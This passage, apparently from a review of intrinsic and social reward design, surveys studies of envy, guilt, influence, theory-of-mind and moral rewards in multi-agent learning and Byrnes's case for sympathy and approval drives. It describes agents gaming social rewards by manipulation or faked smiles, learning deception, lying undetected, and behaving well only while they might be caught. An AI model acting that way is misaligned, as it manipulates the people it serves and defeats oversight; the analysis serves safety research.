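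Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) also tested drives without combining them. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, they trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 different intrinsic rewards, one at a time, and compared its behaviour and internal activity with recordings from real flies. The simulated fly chose among seven movements, such as walking forward, turning left and grooming. In the final test, on a simulated treadmill in the dark, nine of the 20 rewards produced a fly that never turned or turned in only one direction. A single drive can therefore produce very narrow behaviour, at least in surroundings this bare.

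The best match to real flies came from DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"). This method gives the agent a random label at the start of each episode and rewards it for behaving in a way that lets a second network guess the label. The agent therefore learns a distinct habit for each label and keeps to it for the whole episode. Nine simulated flies, each with a different label, covered much of the same range of preferences for left or right turns as nine real flies.

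Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow a fairly fixed strategy while the population as a whole uses many. This resembles the agent that tosses a coin at the start of its life to choose between exploring and keeping company, and so balances the two only on average.

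## Adding social drives

An agent can explore or practise alone, but a social reward depends on what other agents do, feel or believe, so the agent can earn more of it by influencing them. Suppose a designer rewards a household robot whenever its camera detects its owner smiling. The robot could do something the owner enjoys, nag until the owner smiles to make it stop, or hold up a photograph of the owner smiling. All three earn the same reward, although nagging manipulates the owner and the photograph provides only the appearance of a smile.

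A curious agent stuck in front of a noisy TV mostly wastes time, but an agent that exploits a flaw in a social reward may harm someone. Raising the weight on a social reward also strengthens the incentive to exploit its flaws, so the agent may become more manipulative without becoming kinder.

### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a social reward from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Agent $i$ receives

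$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's reward from the game, $N$ is the number of agents, and $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s rewards in which older ones count for less. The $\alpha$ term penalises the agent for being behind the others, which resembles envy, and the $\beta$ term penalises it for being ahead, which resembles guilt.

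Groups of five agents played two games in which each apple gave a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain, so picking too many eventually leaves none. In both games, an agent could fine another, which reduced its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

In Cleanup, two agents in each group of five guilty agents consistently cleared waste, and these groups earned far more than groups of ordinary agents. Envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could make the whole group harvest sustainably by fining those that took too much. The fines destroyed a large part of the group's gains.

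A sweep over the weights gave the strongest results at $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. An agent that is 1 unit behind all four others then loses 5 per step, the value of five apples, while an agent 1 unit ahead of them loses only 0.05. With an envy term this large, an agent can gain by making others poorer. If three of the other agents are level with the envious agent and one is 10 units ahead, envy subtracts 12.5 per step. Fining the leader uses up 1 unit of the agent's own reward, which puts it 1 unit behind the other three and subtracts another 3.75. Guilt at leaving the target far behind subtracts only about 0.5. These losses total about 5.25, less than the 12.5 from envy, so the agent gains from the fine immediately.

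Hughes and colleagues also observed envy and guilt separately in simple two-player tests. Guilty agents gave away apples even when this reduced their own supply. Envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, although they gained none. The benefits disappeared when the program delivered the social term late, so timing mattered as well as weight. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked only if most of the group had it.

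### Influence over other agents

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same two games to test the influence reward, which pays an agent for changing what its neighbours do. They combined it with the game's reward in a weighted sum:

$$r_k = \alpha e_k + \beta c_k$$

In this formula, $e_k$ is agent $k$'s reward from the game and $c_k$ is its influence reward. In the basic version, the program calculated influence directly from the other agents' policies. In a second version, agents could send messages and were rewarded for influencing others through them. In a third, each agent learned its own model of the others and used it to estimate its influence. The table gives the group's final score and the best weight Jaques and colleagues found for influence.

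| Agents | Cleanup score | Harvest score | Best $\beta$, Cleanup | Best $\beta$, Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social reward | 89 | 485 | – | – |
| Envy and guilt (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 | – | – |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 | 0.146 | 0.224 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 | 2.752 | 4.825 |
| Influence with a learned model | 392 | 588 | 0.620 | 2.521 |

Every version beat agents without a social reward, but none was best in both Cleanup and Harvest. The best weights differed by a factor of 33, partly because the versions used different measures of influence. But even with the same measure, the best weight for agents with a learned model was about four times as large in Harvest as in Cleanup. A weight that suits one environment may therefore be badly wrong in another.

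At the smallest weight, 0.146, the game's reward clearly dominated. In basic Cleanup, the measure of influence can't exceed about 0.69 per neighbour (with natural logarithms), so with four neighbours, influence could add at most 0.40 per step, less than half the reward for one apple.

The largest weights were safe for a different reason. The agents that sent messages had one policy for moving and another for speaking, and only the speaking policy received the influence reward. In Cleanup, the best result came from giving that policy no game reward. The influence reward therefore controlled what the agents said but could not stop them from collecting apples. A designer can avoid competition between drives in this way whenever a social drive has its own actions that don't interfere with the other drives. Few social activities interfere as little as sending a symbol, though. Keeping someone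 company, for example, takes time that the agent could spend on its other drives.

Messages also limit manipulation, because a listener rewarded only by the game learns to ignore messages that don't help it. Jaques and colleagues found that the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They note that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, since a speaker that lies loses influence over time but might succeed once.

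Influence through actions has no such safeguard. In a small test, one agent could free another from a box or eat apples. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of trials. The trapped agent benefited, but an agent able to lock a neighbour in could earn influence from that too. Jaques and colleagues accept that influence need not be cooperative. They also cite work in which game characters designed to maximise their influence on a player's future state mostly stayed near the player.

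### Caring about the total

A more direct way to give an agent concern for others is to add their rewards to its own. Jaques and colleagues tried this with a weight $\eta$ on the sum of the other agents' rewards:

$$r_k = e_k + \eta \sum_{i \neq k} e_i$$

They searched values from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best in both games. The group's score rose, but rewards were extremely unequal across agents. In Cleanup, they found no solution with a group score above 20 in which every agent earned something.

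This is the corner solution again, with agents in place of activities. If one agent is slightly better placed to pick apples, the sum of the agents' rewards is highest when that agent picks them all and the others clean. Adding the square roots of the rewards instead would favour sharing, for the same reason it favours variety among drives. A designer who adds a social drive therefore has to choose how to combine people's interests as well as how to combine drives.

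*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) presents a framework in which a designer chooses whose empowerment an agent maximises. It instead treats other agents as interference with someone's control over the future, and leaves rewards for influencing those agents to later work.

### Predicting others' beliefs

Some social rewards concern what other agents think. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) rewarded agents for predicting each other's beliefs. The total reward was $r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{ToM}}$, where $r_{\text{ToM}}$ is the negative of the average prediction error and $\lambda$ is the weight on $r_{\text{ToM}}$.

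The social reward was tested in a game of deception with two landmarks, one of which was the target. A team tried to get close to the target while keeping an adversary away from it, and the adversary had to infer the target by watching the team. When every agent learned to state its own beliefs but none earned the social reward, the team averaged 2.21 and the adversary −15.17. Giving the reward only to the team raised its score to 2.76 and lowered the adversary's to −17.78. Giving it only to the adversary lowered the team's score to 1.64 and raised the adversary's to −14.01.

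Whichever side had the reward did better and its opponent did worse, so a drive to understand others can make an agent a better deceiver. An agent could also get this reward by keeping others ignorant, since beliefs that never change are easy to predict. Oguntola and colleagues report scores only for the best settings, averaged over five runs, so the results don't show how behaviour depends on $\lambda$.

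### Mixtures of motives

Reyes and colleagues (2022) combined two kinds of curiosity in teams of agents. Each agent earned one reward for errors in predicting its own next observation and another for errors in predicting the whole team's. They reported that, in navigation tasks with rare rewards, teams explored more efficiently with the summed reward than with simpler forms of curiosity. The team reward depends only on what is new to the team, so it is closer to shared curiosity than to concern for others. Scale matters here too, because adding up the errors for five agents' observations would make the team term about five times as large as the individual one.

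In 2011, Kathryn Merrick and Kamran Shafi gave agents different strengths of three motives from psychology: achievement, affiliation (wanting good relations with others) and power. Achievement favours moderately difficult goals, power favours high-value goals, and affiliation favours low-value goals, which are less likely to cause conflict. Each agent adds the three motives' scores for each goal, and agents with different motive strengths choose different goals.

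An invented example shows how a mixture can hide a dominant motive:

| Goal | Affiliation | Achievement | Power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Medium value | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| High value | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |

When the three motives are equally strong, the agent chooses the medium goal, as it would with the achievement motive alone, because affiliation and power have opposing effects that cancel out. An agent with a balanced profile can therefore behave as if it had no social motives. If the power motive is twice as strong, the medium goal still scores higher, by 2.5 to 2.3, but tripling its strength makes the agent switch to the high-value goal.

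### Moral rewards for language models

Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi (2024) used social rewards to fine-tune a language model with 2 billion parameters on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One moral reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Another gave it the sum of both players' payoffs. They reported that moral training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of what it learned carried over to other simple games.

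The two rewards respond differently as the gain from defecting grows. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, any penalty above 2 deters defection, and the summed reward also favours cooperating, by 6 to 5. If the defector gets 50 instead, the penalty must exceed 47. The summed reward now favours defecting, by 50 to 6, because the sum is the same whichever player receives the 50.

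*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) builds on this work with an explicit moral weight, $\kappa$, between 0 and 1. An agent with this kind of preference values an action $x$, when its partner does $y$, as

$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's payoff, and the second term is the payoff it would get if both players acted as it does. With the payoffs above, a payoff of 1 each for mutual defection, and a partner that cooperates half the time, the agent cooperates when $\kappa$ is above 0.43. If the payoff for betrayal rises from 5 to 10, $\kappa$ must be above 0.67, so an agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 would switch from cooperating to defecting. The paper used such preferences to generate examples for fine-tuning GPT-4o, so the weight shaped the training data and was not part of a reward during training.

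*MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models towards one moral framework at a time. Training on deontological reasoning (following duties and rules) raised a model's score for that framework on unfamiliar dilemmas by 0.450, to 0.657, while its scores for utilitarian and virtue ethics fell to 0.265 and 0.079. The three scores add up to 1, apart from rounding, so they seem to be shares, where a rise in one must lower another. The falls may therefore not mean that one moral drive suppressed the others, as the model could be as good at utilitarian reasoning as before.

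*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* argues for combining fixed moral rewards with reward models learned from people's preferences. Fixed rewards are transparent and cheap but can't adapt to different users as learned ones can. Combining them would add one more term to balance, and the learned model might favour whatever looks moral to the people judging.

### Byrnes's case for sympathy and approval

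The experiments so far added a social reward to improve cooperation or performance. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that human-like social drives could be essential for making highly capable agents safe. He reasons by analogy with the human brain, and no one has tested his argument by building such an agent.

Byrnes thinks curiosity needs guidance because an agent can be curious about anything. It might spend all its time studying the shapes of pebbles, or the endless patterns that some simple programs produce, so it also needs a drive to pay attention to people. Others reply that an agent seeking empowerment would study people anyway, because influence over them is a powerful form of control. That may explain why an agent would be interested in people, but it doesn't explain why it would care what happens to them.

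He proposes two rewards to supply that concern. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to believe that someone else is happy and unpleasant to believe that they are suffering. Approval reward makes it pleasant when other people think well of the agent, or when it imagines that they would. He argues that in people, imagined approval grows into pride, which can make someone act honestly when nobody is watching.

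*Reward Function Design* sets out his technical argument, which is about what a reward can detect. He calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible actions or the state of the world. Such a reward can penalise only the lies it detects, so an agent that learns from it may learn to lie without getting caught. Inequity aversion has the same limitation, because the guilt term would not penalise an agent that hid its apples from the scoring program.

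Curiosity depends on the agent's own model, and Byrnes thinks human social drives do too, with the brain's reward system responding to what a person is thinking. In his example, someone who sees a spider and closes their eyes is still afraid, so the reward system has to respond to the belief that a spider is nearby. Sympathy likewise has to respond to the belief that a distant friend is in pain. To copy this, a designer would need to identify such beliefs inside a trained network, which is much harder than recording a score.

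Byrnes expects the sympathy and approval rewards to restrain each other. Sympathy alone could lead a powerful agent to drug everyone into permanent bliss. Approval adds respect for norms and for what people want, but on its own it could encourage flattery. He also argues that some intermediate strength should make sympathy important without letting it take over, since it overrides every other motive if it is strong enough and has no effect if it is weak enough.

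Byrnes's conclusion doesn't follow for a plain weighted sum of rewards, because raising one weight can switch the agent abruptly from pursuing only one drive to pursuing only the other. The argument is more plausible if the rewards have diminishing returns, or if many actions serve both drives.

Byrnes has several doubts about how these drives would generalise. An agent might not see people as deserving sympathy, or might extend it to teddy bears and spend resources on their welfare. Its good behaviour might depend on a small chance of being caught, and disappear once it became far more powerful than anyone who could object. Byrnes thinks pride might survive such an imbalance of power under the right conditions. The agent might also gradually change social norms until they permitted whatever its sympathy drive favoured. Human drives develop in a human body and culture, so even an exact copy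 could produce different behaviour in a machine.

### Does a fixed social weight lose its hold?

As an agent becomes more capable, it may find so much to learn and control that its social drive no longer affects its choices. In the ten-hour example, an agent with a weight of 4 on company and 1 on the other drives spends all 10 hours in company. If better learning raises the yield of exploring by just over a third, the agent spends all 10 hours exploring, even though the weights are the same.

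This worry depends on four premises:

1. The agent adds its rewards with fixed weights.
2. The drives compete for the same time or the same actions.
3. Greater capability raises the reward from curiosity or mastery by more than the reward from social activity.
4. The agent's behaviour follows the changing sum.

None of the studies of social rewards above kept the weights fixed while making agents more capable. The best weights in Cleanup and Harvest differ fourfold, so a suitable weight depends on the environment, but this is at most indirect evidence about the effect of capability. A direct test would train agents of increasing size with the same weights and measure each drive's return.

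The third premise is the most doubtful. A fast learner gains more information per hour but also exhausts a finite environment sooner, so its curiosity may fade before it interferes much with the social drive. Empowerment can keep growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can produce. If an agent has four neighbours that each choose among eight actions, its average influence can't exceed 3 bits per neighbour, or 12 bits in total. At equal weights, empowerment exceeds that limit only when the agent can produce more than 4,096 distinguishable outcomes. Doubling the weight on influence raises that threshold to about 17 million. A fixed weight can therefore keep empowerment from dominating through a large increase in control, but not an unlimited one.

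A more capable agent might also earn more social reward. An agent that understands people well can be better company, but it can also flatter and deceive them more effectively. The social drive could then dominate the others, with bad results.

The fourth premise can fail because a trained agent acts on what it has learned to value, which may differ from its reward. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug, even though taking it would be rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Similarly, an agent that had learned to value its companions might avoid a new source of curiosity that would draw it away from them. This would protect the social drive only as long as further training didn't change those values.

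The most reliable solution is to give up the first premise. If curiosity has a set point, a more capable agent satisfies it sooner and has more time for company. In the earlier example with needs that grow back, holding curiosity steady took 30% of the agent's time, and this would fall to 3% if exploring yielded ten times as much. Diminishing returns give weaker protection unless they are logarithmic. After the same tenfold rise, an agent that adds the square roots of its rewards cuts its time in company from 1.67 hours to 0.30, while one that adds their logarithms still spends 3.33 hours in company. An agent that puts company first, up to a threshold of 2 units, also keeps 2 hours for it however rewarding exploration becomes.

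None of these rules ensures that the agent's social contact is real. If a capable agent finds a way to fake contact that yields 10 units an hour, it reaches the threshold of 2 units in 12 minutes and spends the rest of the day on its other drives.
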